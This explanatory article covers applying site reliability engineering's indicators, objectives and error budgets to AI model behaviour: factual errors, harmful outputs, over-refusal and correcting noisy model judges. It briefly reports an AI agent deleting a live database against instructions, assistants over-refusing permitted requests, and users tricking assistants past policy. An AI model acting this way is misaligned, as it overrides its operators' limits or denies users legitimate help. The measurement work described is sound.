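# Service level indicators, objectives and error budgets for AI model behaviour

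## What service level objectives and error budgets are, and why people apply them to AI models

Site reliability engineering (SRE) applies the methods of software engineering to running online services. It began at Google more than two decades ago, according to *AI in SRE*, a paper from the company by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues. Its central idea is to treat failure as a quantity that a team can plan for. Engineers measure how often a service fails and choose how much failure they will accept over a set period. That accepted amount is the error budget, which the team uses up largely by releasing new software, because new software causes failures.

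For most of the history of SRE, a failure meant that a page did not load or loaded too slowly. A chatbot can respond promptly and still give a false answer. Some engineers who run AI systems therefore argue that error budgets should also count failures in what a model says and does, such as factual errors and harmful output.

### Indicator, objective, agreement, budget

The accounting starts from a service level indicator (SLI). O'Reilly's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the first edition of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), uses the term broadly, for any precisely specified measurement of how well a service performs. Google's later workbook is stricter: Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends a ratio of good events to total events, where an event is whatever unit the team counts, such as a request or a search. Some events do not belong in the count at all. A garbled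 request that no server could answer is one of them, and the events that remain are the valid ones. So:

SLI = good events ÷ valid events

In a worked example from O'Reilly's *The Reliability Stack*, 59,982 out of 60,000 page loads are good, which gives 99.97%. Expressed as a ratio, every indicator runs from 0% (nothing works) to 100% (nothing is broken), so one set of tools for alerts and reports can handle them all.

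A service level objective (SLO) is the target that an indicator must meet over a stated period, called the window. A target such as "99.9% of requests succeed" is incomplete without a window. A service that fails completely for ten minutes misses that target badly over an hour but may still meet it over a month. Google suggests the most recent four weeks as a good general-purpose window.

People often confuse the objective with a service level agreement (SLA), which is a contract with customers that attaches consequences to missing a service level. O'Reilly's test is to ask what happens if the service misses its target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is an SLO. Google Search has no SLA with the public, although Google loses reputation and advertising revenue whenever Search is down. Google's paid office software does have an SLA. *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of Google's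 2016 book, describes a typical arrangement for that software, with an external target of 99.9% per quarter, a stricter internal target, and penalties in the contract. The stricter target gives engineers time to react before Google owes penalties.

The error budget is what the objective leaves over:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × valid events in the window

Google gives the example of a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a daily objective of 99.99%. The objective lets 0.01% of requests fail, so the budget is 250 errors a day. An older way to express the same target is in time, and 99.99% over a year allows 52.56 minutes of downtime. Google finds that measure of little use for its own services because a global service is nearly always up somewhere. Counting events instead of minutes also lets people apply error budgets to AI models, since they can count wrong answers if they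 have a rule for judging them, but can't time how long a model was wrong.

When the error budget is a number, each incident can be measured by the share of the budget it uses. A service with 3 million requests in four weeks and an objective of 99.9% is allowed 3,000 errors, so an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

### Why the target is not 100%

Google's engineers hold that 100% reliability is the wrong target for most services, partly because of cost. A further step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before it, in duplicate machines and in the time of engineers who could have been building something else. In Google's worked example, a service with $1 million in revenue would improve from 99.9% to 99.99%. If every request is worth the same, the extra 0.09% of successful requests brings in $900, so the improvement loses money if it costs more than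 that.

Users would hardly notice the difference anyway. They reach the server through a phone and a network, which fail far more often than a well-run data centre. Google has measured typical background error rates of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, and a server that fails less often than that adds little to the failures users already experience.

Google calls change the number one source of outages, so a team that is never allowed to fail can't release anything, and its customers eventually leave for a product that has improved. Its engineers also spend all their time reacting, because every failure breaches the objective.

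Google also tries to keep services from doing much better than their objectives, because other teams come to rely on the performance they actually get and suffer when a service falls back to its objective. Chubby, an internal Google service, was so dependable that its engineers introduced planned outages.

The arguments from cost and change apply reasonably well to language models. Developers have not produced a model that never errs, so a rule against any false answer would forbid every release. The argument about unreliable phones and networks is weaker. A dropped connection masks a server error because the two look the same to the user, who reloads the page in either case. Network faults don't look like confident false statements, so they can't mask a model's errors in this way, though mistakes by the web pages and people the user would otherwise have consulted might. Even for conventional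 software, Google makes exceptions for private data and safety-critical systems.

### The dispute behind the error budget

Google designed the error budget to settle a conflict between its product developers and its reliability engineers. It judged developers largely on speed and reliability engineers on whether the service stayed up, so developers had a reason to release code quickly and reliability engineers had a reason to resist. The developers knew how much work a change took, while the reliability engineers knew the condition of the live systems, so neither group had the full picture. They disagreed about how much to test, how often to release, and how long to try a new version on a small part of the traffic before releasing it to everyone. Most teams reached an informal balance, but Google points out that they could rarely prove it was a good one and not just the result of who negotiated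 better.

The error budget replaces the haggling with a procedure. Product managers set the objective, and the monitoring system, which Google describes as a neutral third party, measures what the service achieved. The remaining budget is the failures permitted minus the failures measured, and developers may release while any of it is left. When it runs out, releases stop for a time and the team works on testing and repair. Engineers call this bang-bang control, as in a thermostat that is either on or off. A gentler version slows releases when the budget is nearly gone, and teams can track how fast failures use it up (the burn rate) for early warning.

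An error budget's effect on incentives matters more than its arithmetic. Developers with plenty of budget left can take risks, but those who have almost run out will ask for more testing themselves, because another outage would stall their own launch. Failures that no developer caused, such as a broken network link, also count against the budget, so everyone shares responsibility for uptime. A team that cannot launch the features it wants may also choose to loosen the objective, which lets it move faster but visibly lowers the reliability target.

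Objectives and error budgets work only if reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. Google also wants product managers, developers and reliability engineers to agree on a written policy for what happens when the budget is exhausted. Without that commitment, teams report the objective but don't use it to make decisions.

### What a success code leaves out

The main worked example in Google's workbook is a mobile phone game. Its availability indicator counts responses with status codes in the 500s, which signal a server error, as failures and all other responses as successes. If a language model ran behind the same interface, it could answer a question about the dose of a medicine with a fluent paragraph that gave the wrong number. The server would still return a success code at normal latency, so the response would count as good under both the availability and latency indicators,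 and the error budget would not shrink.

Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* lists correctness as a concern for every system, and *The Site Reliability Workbook* suggests ways to measure it for data pipelines, such as feeding in records whose correct output is already known. But *Site Reliability Engineering* also describes correctness as often a property of the data in a system, and so "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet". That division of labour suits a storage service but not a chatbot, because the chatbot's answers are the product.

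Todd Underwood, who founded machine-learning SRE at Google and went on to lead reliability at Anthropic, rejects the division. In Google's *The One with AI and Todd Underwood*, a podcast episode apparently from spring 2025, he argues that model quality, measured end to end, is the only objective that people working on machine-learning reliability can have. His example is a payment-fraud detector that runs on healthy servers but labels every transaction as fraud, so the business cannot take any payments. His host, Steve McGhee, had used the phrase "it's up, but it's weird" for the chatbot version of the problem.

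Underwood's fraud detector is an easy example because people soon notice when a model blocks every payment. A chatbot that errs in 2% of its answers instead of 1% is harder to notice, and Underwood chose the detector because hallucinations (facts that a model makes up) are a subtler problem. His argument is a good reason to make reliability teams responsible for quality, but it doesn't include a way to measure it. He does offer a rule of thumb for finding the cause of a drop in quality. If a new model is bad from its first day, whoever launched it is at fault; if five models that had worked for weeks turn bad together, the cause is probably in the systems they share.

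AI companies also have the old dispute between speed and stability. Underwood's impression was that most users would rather have a new model than a steadier old one. He said many would accept one and a half or two fewer "nines" of reliability in return for twice the usage quota (99.9% is three nines, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold). He was talking about whether the service responds at all. Before an operator can set an objective for factual errors, it has to work out whether users would give up accuracy as willingly. An error budget is attractive because it requires the operator to state the answer before a release, as a number that both the people who want to ship and the people who want to wait have accepted.

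*SRE book second edition* (Beyer and Huska, 2026) announced a new edition of Google's 2016 book on 12 October 2026. ITmedia's Japanese report on the announcement, *Googleが「SREの教科書」を10年ぶりに全面改訂 “システム運用の常識”はどう変わった？*, lists what Google considers to have changed in ten years. In Google's view, teams have moved from basic availability measures and hand-managed error budgets to layered objectives written from the user's point of view, alerts based on how fast the budget is being used up, and automatic enforcement of the budget policy. These changes concern how teams use objectives, and the new book may or may not word its definitions differently. Google now asks reliability engineers both to use AI in their own work and to keep AI systems reliable. The second task includes dealing with the uncertainty of a model's outputs, as well as more familiar matters such as response times and clusters of AI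 chips.

The third chapter of the 2016 book, *Embracing Risk*, made the case for error budgets. In *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the third chapter instead covers safety engineering, including major outages in which no single component fails. It opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. A language model can likewise give a false answer while every server and network link works correctly. Google still uses error budgets. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that SLOs and error budgets "remain the industry standard", and they use the state of the budget when they assess whether an AI agent may safely act on a live system. However, they are writing about AI that helps to run Google's infrastructure, not about the error rate of a model that answers the public.

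### An invented assistant

A hypothetical assistant answers 1,000,000 questions every four weeks. All the figures in this example are invented for illustration and are not recommendations. The assistant's operator sets one objective for factual errors and another for harmful outputs. Each day the operator draws 2,000 responses at random, and a judge (a person, a model or a fixed rule) labels each one good or bad.

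| | Factual errors | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Objective over four weeks | 99% of answers free of them | 99.99% of answers free of them |
| Failures permitted per 1,000,000 answers | 10,000 | 100 |
| Failures expected among 2,000 daily responses if the assistant is exactly at its limit | 20 | 0.2 |

Suppose the operator releases a new version that makes a factual error in 4% of its answers, and withdraws it after a week. If the assistant answers 250,000 questions that week, it gets 10,000 wrong, which uses up the entire four-week budget for factual errors. Under Google's rule, the operator would then stop releases. An operator who monitored only status codes and latency might have counted all 250,000 answers as successes.

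The budget for harmful outputs is harder to track. In four weeks the judge checks 56,000 responses, or 5.6% of the total. If the assistant produced the 100 harmful outputs its objective permits, about six would appear in the sample, and the operator would have to estimate the rest.

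## Turning a behaviour into an indicator

Before measuring performance against an objective such as "99% of answers free of factual errors", the operator has to decide what one event is, which events to count, what makes an event bad, and whether all events carry equal weight. Without these decisions, two engineers could read the same week of a chatbot's traffic, agree about every false statement in it, and still report error rates that differ by a factor of ten.

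These decisions make up what Google calls an indicator's specification, which states the outcome that matters to users but not how to measure it. An implementation adds the method. For the specification "home page requests that loaded in under 100 ms", one implementation reads the times from the server's log, and another uses a script on the page to report them from the user's browser. The log misses requests that never reach the server, so the two can give different values for the same specification.

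In *AgentSLA*, Jouneaux and Cabot (2025) proposed a machine-readable format for such specifications for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. An agreement names the agent it covers, the target, and any condition that must hold before the target applies. The condition can define the valid events. Each metric has a unit and a figure for its uncertainty, and an averaged metric also has a window. However, their worked example is an average delay of under one second before the agent starts to reply, which can be measured without defining a good answer. They also found no consensus on what quality means for AI software. An operator can use the format to record the rule for a bad answer, but still has to devise that rule.

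### The unit

A chatbot's response usually makes several claims, a conversation contains several responses, and a user may have several conversations. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 responses with five claims each and finds 50 false claims. The error rate per claim is 50 in 5,000, or 1%. If each false claim is in a different response, 50 of the 1,000 responses, or 5%, contain an error. If the false claims come five to a response, only ten responses, or 1%, contain an error. The table extends this example to conversations and users, assuming the responses went to 100 users who each had two conversations of five responses.

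| Unit | Number of units | Bad units if the errors are spread out | Bad units if the errors cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 50 (1%) |
| Response | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Conversation | 200 | 50 (25%) | 2 (1%) |
| User | 100 | 50 (50%) | 1 (1%) |

Random errors give results closer to the spread-out column. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, about 4.9% of responses and 22% of conversations contain at least one error, and about 39% of users encounter one. A 99% objective is therefore much stricter when measured per user than per claim.

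The choice of unit also affects which changes to the model look like improvements. An operator that counts claims can halve its error rate by having the model add five obvious truths to every answer, although users still read the same 50 falsehoods. If the operator counts responses, longer answers raise the error rate because they have more chances to go wrong. At the same accuracy per claim, a model that makes ten claims per answer instead of five errs in 9.6% of its responses. That seems the smaller distortion, since someone who reads a longer answer is more likely to be misled. *SLOs for Non-Deterministic Systems*, a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, also defines the hallucination rate as the share of responses that contain fabricated claims.

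Some failures only show over a whole conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer. The model may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Signs of danger can also be spread across messages that look ordinary one at a time. A judge who reads only single responses will miss such cases. The operator can keep the response as the unit and still show the judge everything that came before it. The operator can also measure the share of conversations with at least one bad response, which would show whether failures are concentrated in long conversations.

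For an agent, the natural unit to measure is the task. In the tianpan.co post's example, a ten-step process in which each step succeeds 90% of the time finishes correctly only about 35% of the time, so an indicator that counted successful steps would greatly overstate the agent's reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure compliance as the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of a list of rules, such as a ban on destructive operations. They mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the agent had completed nine steps properly before the deletion, an indicator that counted steps would have scored the failed task at 90%.

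### Valid events

Some requests give a model no chance to make the kind of error the operator wants to measure. Under its 99% objective, the invented assistant could make 10,000 factual errors in the 1,000,000 answers it gives over four weeks. Suppose 400,000 of those answers were poems, small talk or reworded sentences. The 10,000 errors would then be 1% of all answers but 1.7% of answers to factual questions. If users asked for more poems in December, the error rate across all answers would fall even though the model had not changed.

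The distortion is far greater when the situation is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimates were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages for suicide, and 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

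The figures for users are several times larger than those for messages because one flagged message is enough to count a user, while all of that user's other messages add to the denominator of the message figure. For psychosis and mania, the ratio is seven to one. The average affected user therefore sent about a seventh as many flagged messages in a week as the average user sent messages of any kind. This estimate is rough because OpenAI rounded both figures. The two suicide figures don't allow even this rough comparison because they use different criteria. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the message figure also covers implicit signs and thoughts of suicide.

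These numbers measure the prevalence of a condition among users, as it appears in what they write, not how well ChatGPT behaved. A behavioural indicator would take the messages with signs of suicidal intent as its valid events and measure the share of them that received a bad reply. In 10 million messages, a prevalence of 0.05% gives 5,000 valid events. If the model mishandled 100 of them, it failed 2% of the time with people who may have been in danger. If the operator used all 10 million messages as the denominator, the failure rate would be 0.001%. Even if the model mishandled all 5,000, the success rate across all messages would still be 99.95%.

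For the replies themselves, OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had made responses that fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less frequent, depending on the subject. An outsider can't derive an error budget from this relative change, because a 65% fall could take the failure rate from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI also published absolute scores on test conversations. The updated model behaved as desired in 91% of the cases about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% before the update. But OpenAI had chosen those cases because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

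A narrow denominator is harder to measure because someone has to pick out the messages that belong in it. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI expects its estimates to change, possibly a lot, as its definitions and methods change.

### The rule for a bad event

An error budget is a number of failures, so every valid event has to be classed as good or bad. Judges often give a score instead, such as 1 to 5, and the operator uses a cut-off to convert it. With the cut-off at 4, a response that scores 4 or 5 is good and anything lower is bad.

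The cut-off hides all differences between scores on the same side of it. Imagine two versions of a model, each tested on 1,000 responses, of which 980 pass with a 4 or 5. The other 20 all score 3 in one version and 1 in the other. Both versions pass 98% of the time, though the second one's failures are much worse. Raising 300 responses from 4 to 5 wouldn't change the pass rate either. But small changes across the cut-off can move the indicator a lot. If 100 responses slip from 4 to 3, which users might barely notice, the failure rate jumps from 2% to 12%.

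An average score would preserve some of this information, but an operator can't subtract an average from a budget of failures. Google faced the same difficulty with response times and recommends setting several cut-offs, such as 90% of requests finishing within 100 ms and 99% within 400 ms. It gives the same advice for every indicator with an adjustable measure of user unhappiness. For the scores above, an operator could require 98% of responses to score at least 4 and 99.9% to score at least 2. The version with 20 responses at the bottom of the scale would then miss the second target.

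The wording of the rule also determines which replies pass. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* uses a measure called "not_unsafe" for mental-health conversations, which a model passes when it does not produce content that OpenAI's policies disallow. A bland, unhelpful reply could pass. If an operator also required the reply to direct the user to help, the same conversations would get a lower score. Experts would still disagree about where to draw the line. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

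### Weighting by output or by exposure

An operator can measure the error rate per output or per view. The choice makes little difference for a chatbot, because most of its answers have one reader. It matters when many people see the same output, such as a summary above a page of search results. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries, ten of them are false, and the summaries receive a million views in total. The error rate per output is 1%. If one of the false summaries appears on a popular search and receives 200,000 of those views, the error rate per view is at least 20%.

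Google's workbook describes a smaller version of the same choice, using a mobile game's table of high scores. Engineers could count the out-of-date records, which treats every record as equally important, or count how often players requested an out-of-date record. The workbook favours counting requests because this follows the user's experience more closely.

Social media companies made this choice years ago for content that breaks their rules. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) reasoned that a piece of hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than one seen ten times in half an hour, so the company would measure how often people see bad content rather than how long it stays up. Meta, Facebook's parent company, calls this measure prevalence and calculates it by dividing the estimated views of violating content by the estimated views of all content. Subtracting prevalence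 from 100% gives a service level indicator whose unit is the view.

Meta's *Prevalence metric* describes how staff sample views from Facebook and Instagram and label the content behind each one as violating or not, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. For some kinds of violation, they sample more heavily where violations are more likely, which narrows the uncertainty. Meta publishes a 95% confidence range, such as 18 to 20 views in every 10,000. When violations are so rare that the sample contains too few, it publishes only an upper limit. The measurement covers the parts of the two services that supply over 90% of views and excludes private conversations.

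The latest values come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook and 0.14% to 0.15% on Instagram. Adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% on Facebook.

YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, the company samples viewed videos, reviewers decide which of them break the rules, and Google combines a quarter's decisions into one estimate with a 95% confidence interval. The interval does not account for reviewers' mistakes. Google excludes livestreams, and it excludes spam because YouTube removes most spam by closing whole channels. CNET's *YouTube shares how many times rule-breaking videos get viewed* reported in 2021 that a view of any length counts, even if the viewer left before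 the offending part.

YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, compared with 0.64% to 0.72% three years earlier. The 2020 figure is too old to be a good guide to the present. Headline figures are often counts of removals, such as the 11.15 million videos in Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US* (2026), which covers April to June 2026. A count of removals can rise because YouTube catches a larger share of the bad videos or because there are more to catch, and it doesn't measure how many people saw them before they were removed.

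Both of these companies have seen their indicators change when their performance had not. Google's *Transparency Report* warns that the violative view rate will rise whenever YouTube's rules expand to cover new kinds of content. The rate rose slightly after YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. An AI operator that changes its definition of a harmful output should therefore number each version and apply the old and new versions to the same sample, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of a stricter definition for a decline in the model's behaviour.

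Outside events can have a similar effect. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose by a third between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to "real world events". A chatbot's harm rate could also rise after a terrorist attack if more users ask about weapons. Meta also credits AI models with closing gaps in enforcement and so reducing nudity on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced in March that AI tools would help measure prevalence in later reports, so part of any change since then might come from the new measurement method.

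Weighting by exposure assumes, as Meta states, that harm is proportional to views. Meta drops this assumption for fake accounts, which it measures as a share of all active accounts, whether or not anyone sees them. Instructions for making a weapon would be another exception, since a single reader may be enough to cause harm.

### Two specifications

The table sets out indicators for the invented assistant. Another operator could reasonably choose differently on almost every line.

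| | Factual-error indicator | Harmful-output indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One response, as the user received it | One response, judged together with the conversation before it |
| Valid events | Responses to requests that call for facts | All responses to users |
| Left out | Requests for fiction, small talk or rewording; staff tests; responses that never arrived | Staff tests; responses that never arrived |
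| Bad if | At least one claim that matters to the request was false on the day of the response | It contains material that the operator's written policy forbids, whether or not anyone acted on it |
| Weighting | Each response counts once | Each response counts once, or once per view if the assistant publishes it |

For the factual indicator, whether an event is valid depends on what the user asked. If it depended on what the response contained, the model's behaviour would affect the denominator. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 factual questions, answers 700, gets 35 of those wrong and replies "I don't know" to the rest. Its error rate is 3.5% of the questions but 5% of the attempts. Either rate is legitimate, but the table uses the first, which counts "I don't know" as a good event. An assistant that never answered anything would therefore have a perfect factual record, so another indicator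 has to count the questions it should have answered.

A claim matters to the request if a user who relied on it would believe or do something different about what they asked. A wrong dose makes a response bad, but a wrong middle initial in a passing mention usually doesn't. If the assistant names a minister who left office last month, the response is bad unless it gives the date its information ends. A response is also bad if it accepts a false assumption in the question, such as "Why did the company go bankrupt?" when it didn't. The judge checks a summary against the document the user asked to have summarized, even if that document contains a mistake. A correction later in the conversation does not make the earlier response good, because the user may already have acted on it.

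The specification also has to say how to count claims that the judge cannot verify. Suppose a judge finds a false claim in 20 of 1,000 responses, and in another 60 finds a claim that nobody could confirm or refute in ten minutes of searching. The error rate is 2% if those 60 count as good, 8% if they count as bad, and 2.1% if they are left out. Counting them as bad would treat many true claims as errors, since the opening hours of a village shop may be accurate and still hard to check. Leaving them out would hide any drift in the model towards claims that nobody can test. In this specification they count as good, and the operator reports their number next to the indicator. Invented references count as bad when the judge can show that they are false, for example when a cited court case does not appear in the court's complete register.

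Many answers also express uncertainty. If a response gives the wrong year but adds that the year may be wrong, the user knows what to check, and the response passes under the specification. A standard notice that AI can make mistakes does not excuse an error, because it applies equally to every sentence. A model could also attach a specific warning to every claim, so the operator should check whether the warnings carry information. If the assistant says it is unsure in 300 answers and 290 of them are right, users will learn to ignore the warning. Rabanser and colleagues treat this as a separate property called calibration, for which a model that claims 80% confidence ought to be right 80% of the time.

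For harmful outputs, the difficult cases mostly depend on context. A novel can contain a threat, and a translator may need an accurate version of a racist speech, so the policy has to distinguish depicting something from promoting it. A nurse's question about the lethal dose of a drug may be harmless, but the same question is not harmless from someone who mentioned suicide twenty messages earlier. A response that begins with a refusal and then supplies the forbidden material counts as a bad event. If a filter blocks the material before it reaches the user, the event counts as good, but the operator should still log it because the next one may get past the filter. Meta does something similar with disturbing images, counting the views that took place before it added a warning cover.

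The indicator includes cases where users trick the assistant into breaking its policy, since those users still receive the forbidden material. A weekend of determined attacks can therefore use up the error budget without any change to the model. The indicator also counts an insult and a recipe for poison as one failure each, so the operator will need severity tiers.

### Why harm needs a partner

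A model that refuses every request produces no harmful outputs and scores 100% on the harm indicator. A team that is running out of its harm budget will be tempted to make the assistant more cautious, because this nearly always preserves some of the budget. A second indicator therefore has to measure over-refusal. Its valid events are requests that the policy permits and the assistant could answer. An event is bad if the assistant declines, needlessly says "I don't know", or says so little that the user has to ask elsewhere.

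Suppose the policy permits 998,000 of the assistant's 1,000,000 requests and forbids 2,000. A stricter filter reduces harmful outputs from 100 to 20 but also blocks 0.5% of the permitted requests. Judged by the harm indicator alone, the change is a clear success. The over-refusal indicator counts the 4,990 permitted requests that were blocked, about 62 for each harmful output avoided. Most people would accept that trade-off to prevent instructions for a bomb, but few would accept it to prevent swearing.

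The over-refusal rate also depends on the choice of denominator. If all the harmful outputs answered forbidden requests, and the old filter never blocked a permitted one, the stricter filter now makes 6,970 refusals and about 72% of them are wrong. Yet 99.5% of permitted requests still get an answer. Mistaken removals on social media can be measured in the same two ways. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrong removals at about one in ten of all removals but fewer than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content produced. For the first half of 2026, Meta reported that around 91% of its enforcement on Facebook and 92% on Instagram was correct, alongside its prevalence figures. The share of removals or refusals that are wrong helps engineers improve a filter. For an error budget, the share of permitted requests that are refused is more useful, because it reflects what happens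 to users who did nothing wrong.

OpenAI tested whether its safety summaries, part of its work on recognising risks that become clear only over time, affected everyday chats. In its internal tests, responses were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference. This is evidence against a large side effect, but a preference test could miss a small rise in refusals, which an over-refusal indicator would count directly.

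A single quality score can hide a large increase in harmful outputs, although it is simpler than separate indicators. Suppose an operator averages four indicators: factual accuracy, freedom from harm, willingness to answer, and style. If freedom from harm falls from 99.99% to 99.90%, harmful outputs become ten times as common, but the average drops by only about 0.02 percentage points. An improvement of 0.1 percentage points in style would more than offset that drop. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

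The paper's safety score has a milder form of the problem. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations, where low severity counts as 0.25 and high severity as 1. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of its tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits high-severity violations in 1%. The paper also defines frequency and severity as separate metrics, so a reader who has both can tell the two agents apart.

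Separate indicators also allow separate budgets. The tianpan.co post suggests error budgets of 5% for factual accuracy, 0.1% for safety violations, 1% for badly formatted output and 10% for relevance. It gives no evidence for these figures, but a single blended budget couldn't set a limit for safety violations fifty times stricter than the one for factual errors. Labelling need not cost much more, because one sample can serve several indicators. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that takes one daily sample of views, which analysts can break down in many ways.

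A team can act on only a limited number of indicators, and Google recommends five types or fewer. Tracking availability, latency, factual errors, harmful outputs and over-refusal already uses all five.

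## Measuring the indicator from live traffic

Nobody can read all 1,000,000 answers that the invented assistant gives in four weeks, so its operator estimates how many are bad from a random sample. A judge labels each sampled answer, and people label some of them again so that the operator can estimate how often the judge errs. The operator uses those error rates to correct the judge's count, then calculates an interval, a range that probably contains the true rate of bad answers.

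### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every valid event has the same chance of selection. Test prompts chosen because they tend to provoke bad responses, like those in OpenAI's mental-health tests, can't replace such a sample. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, a March 2026 model, broke the company's harassment policy on 21% of such prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate in ordinary ChatGPT traffic at 63.4 per 100,000 responses, or about 0.06%.

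The hard cases were also a poor guide to whether behaviour was getting better or worse. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI examined 13 instances in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Scores on the hard cases moved in the same direction as the rate in only seven of them. When the team instead had the new model write the next response in a random sample of past conversations, the results matched the direction of the change in 12 of the 13.

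The judge is usually another language model because human labelling is expensive. At five minutes per response, labelling one day's 2,000 responses would take 167 hours, or full-time work for about 21 people. Williams and colleagues used a version of GPT-5 to label behaviour across about 1.3 million conversations.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe how well a judge performs. Its sensitivity is the share of truly bad responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of truly good responses that it leaves unflagged. If the true error rate is r, the flagged responses are the errors that the judge caught plus the good responses that it flagged by mistake:

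flagged rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Collecting the terms that contain r gives:

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × r + (1 − specificity)

Solving for r gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

r = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives it in the same way for language models that judge other models.

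Suppose the judge flags 26 of a day's 2,000 responses, or 1.3%, and all 2,000 are valid events for the factual-error indicator. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995, the true error rate is 0.008 ÷ 0.795, or about 1.0%, which puts the assistant at the limit of its 99% objective. If the specificity is 0.99, the same 26 flags imply an error rate of only about 0.4%, and more than half of the error budget is left. At a specificity of 0.985, the formula gives a negative error rate, because such a judge would flag about 30 of 2,000 responses even if the assistant made no mistakes, more than the 26 it flagged.

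Specificity has this much influence because about 99 of every 100 responses are good. Lowering specificity by half a percentage point adds nearly ten false flags a day, compared with only 20 truly bad responses. Sensitivity matters less here. If it were 0.60 instead of 0.80, with specificity at 0.995, the estimate would rise from 1.0% to 1.3%. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with people on 99% of the assistant's responses, so the common claim that a judge "agrees with people 99% of the time" is nearly useless for this purpose.

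The denominator of the formula, known as Youden's J, measures how much better the judge does than chance. A judge that flags responses at random has a J of zero, so its labels cannot be corrected. When J is small, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). For imperfect judges, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes instead finding the failure rate that best fits all the labels while keeping the judge's error rates within set limits.

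### How wide the interval is

If the operator knew the judge's error rates exactly, a day's 2,000 responses would give a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 1.6% around the estimate of 1.0%. Four weeks of samples (56,000 responses) with the same share flagged would narrow the interval to between 0.9% and 1.1%.

In practice the operator has to estimate the judge's error rates from the responses that people relabel. Suppose these include 1,000 good responses, of which the judge flagged five, and 100 bad ones, of which it caught 80. This extra uncertainty widens the four-week interval to about 0.4% to 1.6% again. Nearly all of the extra width comes from the specificity estimate, because five false flags are too few to estimate the rate precisely. To reduce that part of the uncertainty to 0.1 percentage points either way, people would have to label about 30,000 good responses, and with that many human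 labels the operator would hardly need the judge.

When failures are rare, human labels for good responses are more useful than the operator might expect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an adaptive method for allocating labels to shorten the confidence interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide whether two reviewers' comments were similar. Against human labels, the judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 0.871, and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968. To build the interval, the researchers repeated the whole calculation 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. Each time, they redrew the 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and drew new values for sensitivity and specificity at random around the measured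 ones.

They redrew whole papers because comments on the same paper are not independent. The operator of an assistant should likewise redraw whole conversations, since one misunderstanding can spoil several responses in a row. The method can understate uncertainty for very good judges. If a judge makes no false flags among 94 good responses, its measured specificity is 1, and every redraw also gives 1. The interval then leaves out the uncertainty in specificity, which may be the largest source of uncertainty.

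That judge would also be too imprecise for the invented assistant, because three false flags in 94 is a rate of 3.2%, about three times the error rate that the objective allows. When the share of cases a judge flags is below its false-flag rate, the study sets the corrected estimate to zero, which avoids a negative number but leaves the true rate unknown.

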